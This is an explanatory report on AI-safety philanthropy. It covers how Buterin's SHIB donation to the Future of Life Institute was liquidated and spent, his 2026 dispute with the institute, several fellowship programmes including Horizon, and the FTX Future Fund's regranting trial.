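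The gift to CryptoRelief became public on 12 May. It consisted of more than 50 trillion SHIB and some other meme coins, with a quoted value of about $1.2 billion. In the previous three weeks, the fund had handed out $1.4 million worth of supplies.

### Why a quoted price overstates a large holding

A token's quoted price comes from recent trades, which may have been for a few hundred dollars each. Multiplying that price by 50 trillion gives a realistic value only if all 50 trillion tokens can be sold at that price, but a thin market has few buyers near it.

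SHIB's price was especially misleading because traders did not expect Buterin to sell. It fell 33% on the news of his gift, when CryptoRelief still held most of its tokens. Two other coins he donated fell 44% and 57%.

Some crypto exchanges are automated, and traders swap tokens for dollars from a shared pool. In a common design, the number of tokens in the pool multiplied by the number of dollars must stay the same after every trade, ignoring fees. If the pool holds *D* dollars, someone who sells tokens with a quoted value of *V* receives *DV*/(*D* + *V*). For a pool with $20 million in it, the formula gives:

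| Quoted value of the tokens sold | Seller receives | Share of quoted value |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $952,000 | 95% |
| $20 million | $10 million | 50% |
| $600 million | $19.4 million | 3% |

The pool can't pay out more than $20 million, however many tokens the seller has. Buterin probably reasoned this way when he guessed that the institute would get $10 million to $25 million for its half.

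A patient seller can do much better if new buyers keep arriving. Suppose the holder of the $600 million sells $2 million worth at a time and waits for new buyers to push the price back up after each sale. Each sale then brings in $1.82 million, and all 300 together bring in $545 million. Kris Marszalek, who runs the exchange Crypto.com, thought CryptoRelief should sell slowly, partly to avoid a panic. However, the price could collapse for some other reason before the seller has finished.

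### How much the institute received

InfluenceWatch's *Future of Life Institute* puts the nominal value of the institute's tokens at $665.8 million, well below the $1.2 billion quoted for CryptoRelief's half. The difference is probably largely because the tokens' price fell before the institute recorded the gift.

In its 2021 tax return, the institute reported $670.5 million in contributions from all donors and a $123.6 million loss on asset sales, according to ProPublica's *Future Of Life Institute*. If nearly all of that loss was on the tokens, they brought in about $542 million, which would be 81% of their nominal value and at least 20 times what Buterin had expected.

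Buterin put the proceeds of the sale at around $500 million. That figure covers the institute alone, since its tax returns show that its assets rose from $2.4 million at the end of 2020 to $537.2 million a year later, after it had spent $16.1 million. CryptoRelief's sales were separate and, by Buterin's account, similarly successful.

The institute had raised $482,479 in 2020, so its income rose more than a thousandfold in a year. It reported no salaries that year. In 2022 it paid its president, the physicist Max Tegmark, $466,421 and its executive director, Anthony Aguirre, $391,144. By 2024 it had 29 employees.

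### Where the money went

The Future of Life Institute had only $11.6 million left at the end of 2022. That year it lost $150.8 million on its investments, over a quarter of what it had at the start of the year, and made $372.7 million in grants, according to the accounts it filed with the German parliament's lobby register.

However, much of the grant money went to organisations run by the same people. The largest known grant, $162.6 million, set up the Lightcone Foundation, according to Kindora's *Future of Life Institute*. This foundation is separate from Lightcone Infrastructure. Aguirre is president of another new charity, the Future of Life Foundation, which received $25 million in 2022, according to Cause IQ. The accounts list the remaining $185 million or so only as grants to charitable organisations.

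The Lightcone Foundation's first tax return, republished by Siviq, lists four directors, all of whom were also directors of the institute: Tegmark, Aguirre, Meia Chita-Tegmark and Jaan Tallinn. The foundation put $10 million into a donor-advised fund at the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which had also handled Musk's 2015 gift. It ended 2022 with $147.7 million, all of which it classed as subject to donor restrictions. The contributions it received had all come from related organisations, so the institute had presumably attached conditions to its grant that Buterin had not attached to his gift.

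Since then, the Lightcone Foundation has covered most of the institute's expenses. It has also given about $10.8 million more to the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, $8 million to the Improve the News Foundation and $1.9 million to the Beneficial AI Foundation, according to Kindora's *Lightcone Foundation*.

The table combines the Future of Life Institute's *2024 FLI Audited Financials* with its 2025 accounts.

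| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grants to other charities | $9.2 million | $7.3 million | $26.7 million |
| Payroll | $2.6 million | $3.6 million | $5.0 million |
| Marketing and communications | $1.0 million | $1.9 million | $5.8 million |
| Other spending | $3.6 million | $4.7 million | $8.7 million |
| **Total spending** | **$16.3 million** | **$17.4 million** | **$46.2 million** |
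| Income from the Lightcone Foundation | $4.3 million | $21.1 million | $45.2 million |
| Income from other donors | $625,000 | $87,000 | $37,000 |

The institute describes part of Buterin's gift as an endowment. An endowment meant to last indefinitely usually pays out around 5% a year. The Lightcone Foundation's payment to the institute in 2025 equalled 31% of what the foundation held at the end of 2022. The foundation can't keep paying at this rate for many years unless its investments have done extremely well or it has received more money from elsewhere.

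Other donors gave the institute less than a thousandth of its income in 2025. The institute says it did only limited fundraising that year, so the small share is partly a choice. But if the endowment runs out, the institute will have to find new donors for almost its entire budget.

The institute's 2024 tax return, also republished by Siviq, lists $1.5 million paid to an association for safe and ethical AI and $750,000 to the Federation of American Scientists to study how AI affects global risk. Another $2.5 million went through the Silicon Valley Community Foundation to recipients including the advocacy group Encode, the journalism charity Tarbell and university research on the consequences of nuclear war. The institute has also funded research fellowships named after Buterin.

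The Future of Life Institute's largest contractor in 2024 was Mithril Security, which received $1.45 million for research on securing computing hardware, while Bryson Gillette, a communications firm, received $1.12 million. The institute reported $277,827 in lobbying fees, but a charity can spend far more than that on influencing public opinion without it counting as lobbying.

### The dispute of March 2026

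Buterin published his post to make clear that his gift did not mean he agreed with the institute's current politics. He wrote that the institute had changed course internally and made cultural and political action its main method, which was quite different from the plan it had shown him. He had raised his concerns with the institute several times before going public.

Buterin's general worry is that coordinated political campaigns backed by large sums of money can easily provoke a backlash, or "solve problems in a way that is both authoritarian and fragile", even if nobody intended that. CryptoPotato's *Vitalik Buterin Distances Himself From FLI’s Push on AI Safety* quotes this part of his post at length.

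His main example was the institute's work on biological risk, which he said relied primarily on building safeguards into AI models and DNA-synthesis machines so that they refuse to make anything dangerous. Users can get around these safeguards with clever prompts or by retraining the model. Buterin fears that people who rely on the safeguards will respond to each failure by demanding more control. They might first try to ban open-source AI, whose safeguards anyone can remove, and then support one trusted company in dominating the world. According to Bitcoinist's *Vitalik Buterin’s SHIB Gift Backfires?*, he warned that such approaches "make the rest of the world your enemy".

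He also objected that governments nearly always exempt their own national security agencies when they restrict a dangerous technology. These agencies can themselves be a source of the danger, and he gave leaks from government laboratories as an example.

Buterin prefers to fund technology that helps people defend themselves. He recently committed about $40 million to secure hardware and related systems for privacy and cybersecurity.

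The institute did not immediately reply to Malwa's request for comment. Buterin says the institute justifies the change by arguing that artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most things people can) is approaching fast and that the large AI companies have huge lobbying budgets. On this view, the 2021 plan is out of date, and a charity that only funded research would leave politics to the companies.

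The institute's work in 2022 was more varied than Buterin's 2026 description of it suggests. That year it organised an open letter against nuclear escalation, which more than a thousand people signed, including seven Nobel laureates, according to its *FLI 2022 Annual Report* (2023). But informing policymakers and the public was already a major part of its work.

The accounts partly support Buterin's claim. Spending on marketing and communications rose sixfold between 2023 and 2025, while total spending rose less than threefold. But marketing was only an eighth of the 2025 total, and grants were more than half. Some of the grants pay for advocacy by other groups, so the institute's support for campaigning could be much larger than the marketing figure. The institute was still funding research on nuclear war in 2024.

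Buterin is right that safeguards on AI models can be broken, but this is mainly a reason not to rely on them alone. His prediction that they will lead to support for one dominant company is a weaker criticism of the institute, which takes no money from companies trying to build artificial general intelligence. Buterin praised its research on how to keep AI from concentrating power. He also welcomed a "pro-human AI declaration" that the institute supported, because it brought together conservatives, progressives and libertarians, and people from America, Europe and China.

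Buterin has continued to argue against relying on one company. In a December 2026 essay responding to the blogger Scott Alexander, he criticised a proposal for a supposedly safe company to seek a decisive lead in AI. EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* reported that he favours open access to models, defences spread across society and international oversight instead.

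### What a donor controls after an unrestricted gift

Buterin's gift was unrestricted, so the institute could spend it at any time and on anything within its mission. The plan the institute showed Buterin helped persuade him but was not a condition of the gift. The institute's *Finances* page describes the contribution as "unconditional" and states that Buterin has no formal or informal role in decisions.

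Buterin therefore has no obvious legal way to get the money back or redirect it. A donor who dislikes what a charity is doing can complain privately, criticise it in public or refuse to give again. The last usually puts the most pressure on a charity, but it has little effect on one that already has enough money for years.

CryptoRelief spent some of its half on medical infrastructure in India and used some to support Balvi, Buterin's own research initiative. The Balvi funding gave Buterin some influence over money he had already given away.

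### Whether other terms would have changed the outcome

Restricting the gift to "existential risk" would have changed nothing, since campaigning about AI falls within it. If Buterin had required the institute to divide the money equally between AI, biotechnology and nuclear weapons, it would have had to keep two-thirds for the other two areas but could still have run the same AI campaigns. A third of $542 million is about $181 million, more than twice the institute's entire spending from 2023 to 2025.

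A ban on political and cultural campaigning would have had more effect. A charity can sometimes get around such a ban by paying for campaigns with other donors' money, but the institute had almost no other money. The ban would probably also have ruled out the declaration that Buterin praised. To impose it in 2021, when he was rushing to dispose of tokens that he thought would soon be worthless, he would have had to foresee a disagreement that he made public five years later.

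Paying in instalments would have let Buterin see how the institute used the money before giving more. Suppose he had sold the tokens himself for the same $542 million, put the money in a donor-advised fund and recommended grants of $54 million a year for ten years. By the end of 2025 the institute would have received about $271 million, and Buterin could have sent the other half elsewhere. However, two instalments would have covered everything the institute spent from 2023 to 2025, so it could still have changed course and saved the rest. Instalments would only have limited how long it could campaign without his approval.

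If Buterin had donated yearly instead, the institute would have had to keep him happy every year. Its staff might have avoided criticising open-source AI, for instance, even if he hadn't asked them to. The institute says the gift helps to guarantee its independence, which is true mainly because Buterin can't take it back.

A seat on the board would have given Buterin earlier information and a vote. Tallinn, for example, has donated to the institute, has been a director since it was founded, and has one of the board's five votes. If Buterin had joined as a sixth director, the others could have outvoted him, and he could already raise his concerns privately. To stop the change of course, he would have needed a veto or several allies on the board, which would have made the institute much more like a private foundation under his control.

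Giving a donor even one vote on the board can make a charity look less independent. An earlier version of the Future of Life Institute's *Finances* page named Tallinn as the only exception to its statement that donors do not influence its positions. The current version adds that he follows the same conflict-of-interest policy as every other director. The institute refuses donations from Anthropic, but Tallinn was an early investor in the company. A board seat for Buterin would have raised similar questions about cryptocurrency and open-source software.

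A cap on the gift would have matched Buterin's expectations best. He thought he was giving away at most $25 million, and he could have asked the institute to pass anything above that to a donor-advised fund. The institute could have spent the $25 million however it liked, but at its later rate of spending, the money would have covered 2023 and about half of 2024. It would then have had to persuade other donors to pay for its campaigns.

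## Fellowships paid for by single donors

A fellowship pays a person for a fixed time, often through a university or another host, and the funder chooses fellows mostly on promise. A project grant pays for a piece of work that the funder has judged from a plan and a budget. A fellow usually has more freedom to change direction than someone with a project grant, but also more to lose if the money stops. For example, a student who loses funding in the third year of a doctorate may have to give up the degree.

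### The Vitalik Buterin fellowships

The Future of Life Institute used some of the money from Buterin's Shiba Inu gift for fellowships named after him. The fellowships were the first part of a planned multi-year, $25 million grants programme (Gilgallon, 2021, *FLI November 2021 Newsletter*). Almost 100 people from 18 countries applied. A panel of 25 external academics chose eight doctoral students and one postdoctoral researcher (Jones, 2022, *FLI July 2022 Newsletter*), about 9% of applicants.

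The doctoral fellowship pays tuition and fees for five years and a stipend of $40,000 a year at universities in the US, UK and Canada, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Technical PhD Fellowships*. It also includes $10,000 for research expenses such as travel and computing. Shortlisted applicants can reclaim application fees for up to five doctoral programmes. The fellowship is open to people starting a doctorate and to existing students who could not otherwise afford to work on the subject.

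That subject is "AI existential safety", which means studying how AI could cause an existential catastrophe or doing technical work that could help prevent one. Work on preventing self-driving cars from crashing counts only if it is part of a plan to reduce existential risk.

Postdoctoral fellows get $80,000 a year and $10,000 for expenses, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Technical Postdoctoral Fellowships*. They need a mentor at the host university who commits in writing to supporting their research. The 2022 fellow's funding was for three years, subject to yearly renewal by the institute based on a progress report.

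Later doctoral classes were much smaller, with three fellows in 2023 and two each in 2024 and 2025. That makes 15 doctoral fellows in all, plus four postdocs. The institute lists 15 papers under the doctoral programme's results, but 11 come from the laboratory of one fellow, Zhijing Jin, who is now an assistant professor at the University of Toronto. The list is probably far from complete, so it is a poor guide to what the fellowships achieved. Three fellows from the 2022 class worked together on one of the other papers, a survey of the problems with training AI systems on human feedback.

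The institute did not take applications in autumn 2026. It said it was pausing to reconsider the programme's direction and gave no date for reopening.

### Half the pay from an AI company

Fellows must also agree to donate half of their gross pay if, within two years of completing the fellowship, they take a job at any company that is racing to build artificial general intelligence and not pushing for strong, binding regulation. The institute names Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, and jobs on their safety teams count too. The donations are monthly, include half of any bonuses and stock options, and must go to a charity that both the fellow and the institute accept.

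Someone earning $400,000 would therefore give away $200,000 a year. A US taxpayer could deduct nearly all of that, so they would pay tax on roughly the half they keep. Stock options are harder to donate, because employees of a private company often can't sell or transfer them.

The pledge has no stated end date. A fellow who joins OpenAI after 23 months seems to owe half their pay for as long as they work there, but would owe nothing if they waited until 25 months. It is also unclear what happens to a student who drops out to join a company before completing the fellowship.

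The institute says it wants a research community free from financial conflicts of interest. This is a reasonable worry, since a student who hopes to work at an AI company has a reason not to criticise it. The institute also considers working at these companies harmful on balance, so it would not want to train their staff. But the companies employ many of the people who do technical safety research and have the most advanced models to study. Strong applicants who want to keep the option of working there can look for funding elsewhere, so the condition probably selects for people who already agree with the institute.

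The terms announced with the 2022 class did not include the pledge. Although the fellowships carry Buterin's name, the condition is the institute's own.

### Open Philanthropy's fellows

Open Philanthropy started paying doctoral students earlier, on similar terms, and chose a new class every year from 2018 to 2022. *Open Phil AI Fellowship* (Bergal, 2021) advertised a $40,000 stipend plus tuition and fees for up to five years, and students who already had funding could apply. Open Philanthropy wanted people interested in the long-term, large-scale effects of AI, but let fellows decide which research would be most valuable.

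| Class | Applicants | Fellows | Share chosen | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | more than 180 | 7 | under 4% | $1.135 million |
| 2019 | more than 175 | 8 | under 5% | $2.325 million |
| 2020 | more than 380 | 10 | under 3% | $2.3 million |
| 2021 | 397 | 5 | 1.3% | $1.3 million |
| 2022 | not stated | 11 | unknown | $1.84 million |

The figures for the first and fourth classes come from Good Ventures' *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2018 Class* and *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2021 Class*, and the rest from Open Philanthropy. All the costs are estimates, because tuition and exchange rates change over five years. Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2021 Class* later put that year's cost at about $1 million for four fellows, though it still described five people, one of whom may have given up the funding.

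These selection rates are lower than the Future of Life Institute's 9%, but the fellows were not necessarily better. Open Philanthropy's call was open to a wider range of machine-learning students, many of whom may have had only a passing interest in risks from AI.

In 2022, five of the eight Buterin doctoral fellows were also Open Philanthropy fellows, and the two funders split the cost equally, according to Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2022 Class*. The five students would have kept half their funding if either funder had failed. The overlap did less for applicants with unusual ideas, who benefit most when funders disagree about whom to support.

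### Shorter grants to individuals

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, also pays people to prepare for a new career. Its *Career development and transition funding* covers graduate degrees, unpaid internships, independent study and sabbaticals, among other things. A software engineer could apply for funding to spend three months training in information security. Applicants can be at any career stage and in any country.

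Applicants submit a proposal and a personal statement of up to 250 words each, a half-page budget and a CV, whereas finalists for the Future of Life Institute's 2015 grants wrote up to 15 pages. Staff aim to decide within six weeks. The programme has no quota and funds everyone who seems good enough, but it may turn down promising people who have found equivalent funding elsewhere. It can also reduce a grant if the recipient later gets other income.

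A similar round of early-career funding in February 2022 came to about $4.83 million over two years, according to Longterm Wiki's *Early-Career Funding for Improving the Long-Term Future*. In May 2026 Coefficient Giving began reviewing applications jointly with BlueDot Impact, which runs AI safety courses and makes similar grants. Coefficient Giving kept the final decisions.

Coefficient Giving has published profiles of four recipients. One, Alexandra Souly, left a job at Microsoft for a master's degree and now tests AI models for the UK AI Security Institute. Another, Bryce Cai, took an internship at the biosecurity group SecureBio that became a permanent job. Cai estimated that the move would have happened several months later without the grant, which suggests that the benefit of a transition grant can be a few months of someone's work rather than a whole career. The funder chose these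 success stories, so they can't show how many recipients returned to their old careers.

FTX money also paid for short programmes in 2021 and 2022, including working stays in the Bahamas and the Atlas Fellowship, a summer programme with scholarships for secondary-school students. Teenagers have hardly any record to judge, so selectors rely almost entirely on signs of potential. A funder that pays for one summer at a time has few unmet commitments if its money runs out, but some people with FTX grants still needed emergency help after the exchange failed.

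### What a five-year promise costs

On the Buterin fellowship's current terms, a student in the US costs $50,000 a year before tuition. This includes $10,000 for research, assuming that it is available every year, as the wording of Oregon State University's *AI Existential Safety PhD Fellowship 2026* suggests. If tuition and fees are $30,000 a year, the total is $80,000 a year, or $400,000 over five years. If they are $60,000 a year, the five-year total is $550,000.

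Open Philanthropy's 2019 class was cheaper, at about $290,600 per fellow. Some of its fellows may have needed less than five years of support, since the programme also accepted students already partway through a doctorate.

Suppose a fund pays $80,000 at the start of each year and keeps the rest in a token. The token's price halves between the second and third payments and otherwise stays the same. The table shows how much is left at each stage, ignoring interest and inflation.

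| | $400,000 in cash | $400,000 in tokens | $640,000 in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the first payment | $320,000 | $320,000 | $560,000 |
| After the second payment | $240,000 | $240,000 | $480,000 |
| After the crash | $240,000 | $120,000 | $240,000 |
| After the third payment | $160,000 | $40,000 | $160,000 |
| After the fourth payment | $80,000 | $0, and $40,000 short | $80,000 |
| After the fifth payment | $0 | $0, and $80,000 short | $0 |

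A fund that starts with $400,000 in tokens runs out halfway through the student's fourth year. To pay the full fellowship, it needs to start with $640,000, 60% more than it would need in cash, because each dollar still owed after the crash requires two dollars' worth of tokens before it. If the price halves just before the second payment instead, the fund needs $720,000.

The fund could avoid this by selling $400,000 of tokens on the first day. It would then miss any rise in the price, but the student gains nothing from a rise.

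The eight doctoral fellowships of 2022 would cost $3.2 million, at $400,000 each. That was less than 1% of the Future of Life Institute's assets at the start of the year, so even that year's investment losses did not threaten the fellowships. During the year the institute moved most of its money to other charities, and by the end of December, paying for the remaining four years of the fellowships would have taken more than a fifth of what it had left. But Open Philanthropy was covering part of the cost, and the institute could expect help from the Lightcone Foundation.

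Funders can also shift the risk to the fellow. Annual renewals, such as the postdoc's, let a funder stop paying after a bad year without formally breaking a promise. The doctoral stipend is still $40,000, as in 2022, so the fellow bears the loss from inflation.

### The dispute over the Horizon fellowships

The Horizon fellowship places people who know about AI, biotechnology and other new technologies in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks in Washington. Open Philanthropy first advertised it under its own name, for placements starting in 2022, and provided almost $3 million for the first class. Remco Zwetsloot, who ran the program, then turned it into a separate charity, the Horizon Institute for Public Service.

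Horizon fellows get about ten weeks of part-time training in how policy is made. They then talk to possible hosts, and if a fellow and a host agree, Horizon pays the fellow to work for the host full-time for a year or two. In 2023 most fellows earned $105,000 a year and recent graduates $70,000. By 2026 salaries ranged from $78,000 to more than $190,000, according to Rutgers University.

In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying for more than a dozen AI fellows in Washington. According to Lazzaro (2023), in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*, three senators who were leading work on AI legislation with the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, each had one. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who was working on plans to license AI, had a fellow who came straight from OpenAI. Other fellows worked in the Departments of Defense, State and Homeland Security.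 Lazzaro called this covert influence and wrote that a 1970 law allows charities to pay such fellows' salaries.

Critics feared that the fellows would steer Congress towards long-term risks and away from rules that would restrict AI companies now. They also saw a conflict of interest, because Open Philanthropy had ties to those companies. It had committed $30 million to OpenAI in 2017, and Dario Amodei, who had once advised it, was running Anthropic.

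Zwetsloot replied in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023) that Horizon takes no policy positions and that fellows and their hosts decide what to work on. Horizon looked for humble people who wanted to work in public service. One fellow had helped run the government's free Covid test programme. Zwetsloot said some former employees of AI companies were quite critical of those companies. Horizon's fundraising policy was to refuse money from donors who seemed to want specific policy outcomes.

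The charge of secrecy was the weaker one, at least against the programme itself, because Open Philanthropy had advertised it. Voters may still not have known who was paying their senator's adviser.

Horizon's reply on independence did not fully address its critics' complaint, which was that a donor might want Congress to pay more attention to extinction than to biased algorithms. A rule against donors who want specific outcomes would not exclude a donor with that aim. The donor would not need to instruct fellows, because paying for more people who know about the subject and care enough to apply could be sufficient. But the hosts also choose their fellows, and a senator can ignore a fellow's advice.

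By 2025, the complaint had shifted to limits on selling advanced chips to China, which many effective altruists support. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* described one fellow who had done work supporting these limits at the House Foreign Affairs Committee. Another worked in the office of Senator Jim Banks, who introduced a bill to give American customers priority in buying the most advanced chips. Banks's office did not respond when asked whether the fellow had helped shape the bill, so the report shows only that the fellow had an opportunity to influence it.

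By then Horizon had placed nine fellows with Republicans in Congress and six with Democrats, and some fellows had published essays criticising apocalyptic arguments about AI. This makes a partisan plot unlikely, but it does not resolve the objection from Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight that fellows were working on policies in which their funder has an interest.

Horizon now has more donors. US tax filings for 2022 to 2024 show $30.1 million from 11 grantmakers, according to Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*. Good Ventures gave the most, $11.8 million, or 39%. Another 47% came from the National Philanthropic Trust and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which host donor-advised funds, so Horizon's funding looks less concentrated than before but is harder to trace. Horizon says it accepts no government or corporate money, according to fundsforNGOs.

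The Horizon fellowship has also grown. Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026) advertised a network of more than 100 fellows and alumni. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* reported that everyone who had completed the fellowship by then had stayed in policy or public service. Horizon's supporters consider this its main success, while critics say it lets a donor who pays for two years affect who works in government for much longer.

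Horizon's origins may also have become more of a liability, because it needs federal agencies to accept its fellows. According to *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026), the Trump administration has attacked effective altruism for promoting AI "doom".

Zwetsloot said in 2023 that fellowships were too small to be a long-term solution and that the government needed its own experts. The House of Representatives has shown little sign of hiring them. In October 2026 Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, was recruiting an AI fellow for his own staff. Irwin (2026) found no other member who directly employed someone to work only on AI (*Rep. Nathaniel Moran is hiring a dedicated AI staffer*).

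## The FTX Future Fund and its regrantors

The FTX Future Fund opened in late February 2022 with money from Sam Bankman-Fried, and by early April it had given budgets to more than 100 people outside its staff. It set aside over $100 million for them to give away in about six months, more than four times what Jaan Tallinn gave from all sources that year. FTX went bankrupt in November, before anyone could judge most of the results.

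Bankman-Fried had set out at the age of 20 to make as much money as he could and give it all to charity. Fortune (2022) cited an estimate that his wealth at one point exceeded $22 billion. Three business associates, Caroline Ellison, Gary Wang and Nishad Singh, also gave large sums to the FTX Foundation, which included the Future Fund.

The fund aimed to improve humanity's long-term prospects. That included making AI safe and preventing engineered pandemics, but also promoting economic growth, improving institutions and supporting effective altruism. At its launch, the FTX Future Fund (2022) planned to give away at least $100 million that year, and in principle up to $1 billion.

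The Future Fund had a team of four: Nick Beckstead, the chief executive, who had worked at Open Philanthropy; Leopold Aschenbrenner; Ketan Ramakrishnan; and the philosopher Will MacAskill. MacAskill later wrote in *A personal statement on FTX* that he had been an unpaid adviser. The team was too small to investigate hundreds of projects itself, so it relied on the regrantors and on more than a dozen outside experts, many of them at Open Philanthropy.

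For the first year, the fund's main goal was to find out which ways of giving could grow very large. It promised "bold and decisive tests", after which it would expand the methods that worked and try something entirely different if they failed. The first two methods it tested were regranting and an open call.

### From a regrantor's idea to a payment

The fund started with a pilot group of 21 regrantors. Some later regrantors came from the staff's networks, but anyone could apply or nominate someone else. The FTX Future Fund (2022) wanted people with good judgment and varied contacts who would think of grants that its staff would miss. It favoured people who didn't already have easy access to money, and it warned that many of the effective altruists it most admired would get no budget. It also made the selection partly random, which was fairer and made being left out less of an insult.

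Each regrantor received a budget of between $100,000 and a few million dollars, with most near the bottom of that range. Any money unused after about six months went back to the fund. Regrantors had to come up with their own ideas, talk to the recipients and check the quality of the work. They then recommended grants to the fund, which paid those it approved.

Staff usually decided on a grant within 72 hours. They looked mainly for possible harm, conflicts of interest and anything that didn't fit the foundation's charitable status. If they saw a warning sign, they used special chat channels to discuss legal trouble, bad publicity, interference with other funders' work and effects on the effective altruism community. They did not try to work out whether each project was the best use of the money. But they were less likely to approve grants to organisations that effective altruist funders already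 supported, because the fund mainly wanted to pay for new things.

The fund's speed mattered to Braden Leach, a law student at Berkeley. A regrantor who liked Leach's paper on the Biological Weapons Convention offered to fund full-time work on biosecurity policy, but Leach also had an offer from a law firm that would not wait. The fund approved $175,000 within 24 hours, and Leach accepted the grant.

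Regrantors could also make investments and attach conditions to them. A co-founder of Manifold, a website where people bet play money on future events, described one such deal, writing as akrolsmir. The regrantor, Linchuan Zhang, had reviewed an earlier application from Manifold for a different fund. He offered $250,000 immediately and another $750,000 if Manifold raised the same amount elsewhere, which forced its founders to learn how to pitch to other investors.

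The fund paid regrantors according to the volume and quality of their grants. Part of their pay depended on whether the fund later supported the same projects itself, and regrantors who did well could get a bigger budget. This gave them a reason to choose projects the staff would like, although the programme was meant to find projects the staff would miss. Tallinn's speculators have a similar incentive.

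More than 50 other people became grant recommenders, who had no budget but could suggest grants to the Future Fund on a short form. The staff gave their suggestions some deference, but the role was much weaker than that of a recommender in the S-process. The fund assigned people partly at random to be regrantors or grant recommenders.

### Where the money had gone by June 2022

The FTX Future Fund (2022) published an update on its first four months. It had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million.

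| | Number | Total | Average | Of which $500,000 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regranting | 168 | $31 million | $185,000 | 11, worth $23 million |
| Open call | 69 | $27 million | $391,000 | 14, worth $15 million |
| Staff-led | 25 | $73 million | $2.9 million | 16, worth $71 million |
| All | 262 | $132 million | $504,000 | 41, worth $109 million |

The amounts are rounded, so they don't quite add up.

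The fund had set out to test decentralised giving, but its own staff had allocated more than half of the money in the traditional way. Five of their largest grants and investments came to about $46 million. They included $15 million for Longview Philanthropy, which makes its own grants, about $14 million for the Centre for Effective Altruism, and $10 million for HelixNano, a company developing a Covid vaccine meant to work against all variants.

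Regranted money was also concentrated in a small number of large grants. Eleven regrants made up $23 million of the $31 million, and one of them, $5 million for the AI research group Ought, was about a sixth of the total. Another 110 regrants of less than $50,000 each added up to about $2 million. More than 20 of these were grants of $3,000 to $20,000 to university students for a summer of research or study.

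Regrantors made 60 of the fund's 76 AI grants and supplied $11 million of the $20 million that went to AI. They supplied only about $1 million of the $30 million for biosecurity and recovery from catastrophes. AI and this second area together received less than two-fifths of the fund's money. Effective altruism received $34 million, more than either area. Some grants had only a loose connection to existential risk, such as $150,000 towards the memoirs of Moncef Slaoui, who had run the US government's Covid vaccine programme.

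By mid-June, regrantors had used less than a third of the money set aside for them. More than half had made no grants, while a few had spent their whole budget and received more. By 1 September, regrantors had committed over $50 million and the staff over $160 million, according to ChainCatcher's *The FTX charity fund Future Fund has committed over $210 million* (2022), so the regrantors' share of the total was still about a quarter. Around half of their money was unspent with a month of the trial left, so they were limited more by a lack of ideas or time than by a lack of funds.

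### What the fund thought of each method

The fund was most enthusiastic about regranting. Its staff had not known about most of the projects that regrantors found, and considered them about as good as the projects they funded in other ways. Regranting also took the team less than half as much time per dollar as the open call, even though much of that time went into setting up the programme.

That comparison leaves out the time spent by the regrantors, whom the fund was paying. It also depends on the few very large regrants, because approving $5 million for Ought doesn't necessarily take a hundred times as long as approving a $50,000 regrant. If the fund had measured its time per grant, or per new person supported, the result could have been quite different.

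The staff also estimated that they would probably have been happy to make about 80% of the regrants, measured in dollars, without deferring specially to the regrantors. They took this as a sign that regrantors weren't wasting money. But the 11 large regrants made up $23 million of the $31 million total, so the staff could have liked all 11 and had doubts about three-quarters of the money in the other 157, and the figure would still be about 80%.

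If the estimate is right, it suggests that regrantors were mainly useful for finding projects that the staff didn't know about but would have approved. Someone without a budget could also do this by sending in suggestions. A budget may still have made people look harder. Several regrantors told the fund that having a budget had made them more ambitious, and one had begun to ask how to make things happen instead of waiting for someone else to do them.

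The fund was less happy with its open call, which gave people three weeks to apply and drew over 1,700 applications. It funded 4% of them. The fund had hoped that founders of technology companies who had read about existential risk would propose new projects, but most of the good applications came from people who already worked in these areas or belonged to the effective altruism community. Some applicants asked for tens or hundreds of millions of dollars, while the fund wanted projects that would start small and grow once they had shown results.

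Readers of the update thought the three-week deadline could explain much of this. Someone with a full-time job and no contacts in the field would have had to hear about the call, think of a project and write a proposal within that time. One reader who followed both effective altruism and Bankman-Fried still didn't hear about the fund until mid-April. The test is therefore weak evidence of whether outsiders would respond to a longer or permanent call.

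Assessing the applications took about twice as long as the fund had hoped. First reviewers gave roughly 340 of them at least 6 out of 10. About 60 of those received money, and they made up nearly all the funded applications. The staff could reject most applications quickly and spent much of their time arguing about the borderline cases.

The Future Fund did not give rejected applicants reasons. Beckstead defended this in the comments on the fund's May post, *Some clarifications on the Future Fund's approach to grantmaking*, saying that feedback would take time to write and that angry applicants might attack bad wording or threaten to sue. One reader replied that the recruitment company TripleByte had given each candidate feedback in about 30 seconds by ticking boxes that inserted prewritten advice. Another said that rejected organisations had to explain to their existing supporters what the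 decision meant. A refusal from one of the largest funders in a small field can harm a charity's reputation, even if the funder only ran out of time to understand the project.

The open call produced some good results. In biosecurity, it brought in proposals for better protective equipment and for killing viruses with electromagnetic radiation. Lionel Levine, a Cornell mathematician, received $1.5 million to start working on AI alignment with students and colleagues. The fund considered the return reasonable but had no plans for another call in the following months.

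Staff-led grants, which had totalled $73 million, turned out as the fund had expected. It judged them quick to make and pretty good, but thought the best projects would mostly have found money elsewhere and were too few to absorb much more. The fund kept making these grants in the background while it concentrated on newer methods.

The Future Fund had already dropped several smaller tests, including a competition for project ideas and a public form for recommending grants, because they produced less useful information than it had hoped. It planned to try prizes and a search for people to found new organisations next.

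### When one regrantor is enough

A regrantor can fund a project that nearly everyone else would reject. This lets regranting find unusual projects, but it also makes harmful ones more likely to get money. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) analysed the general problem in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. Suppose several people can each launch a project that affects everyone, and each will do so only if they think it does more good than harm. Their estimates can be too high or too low, and the outcome depends on the most optimistic one, so a harmful project goes ahead if even one person overestimates its value by enough.

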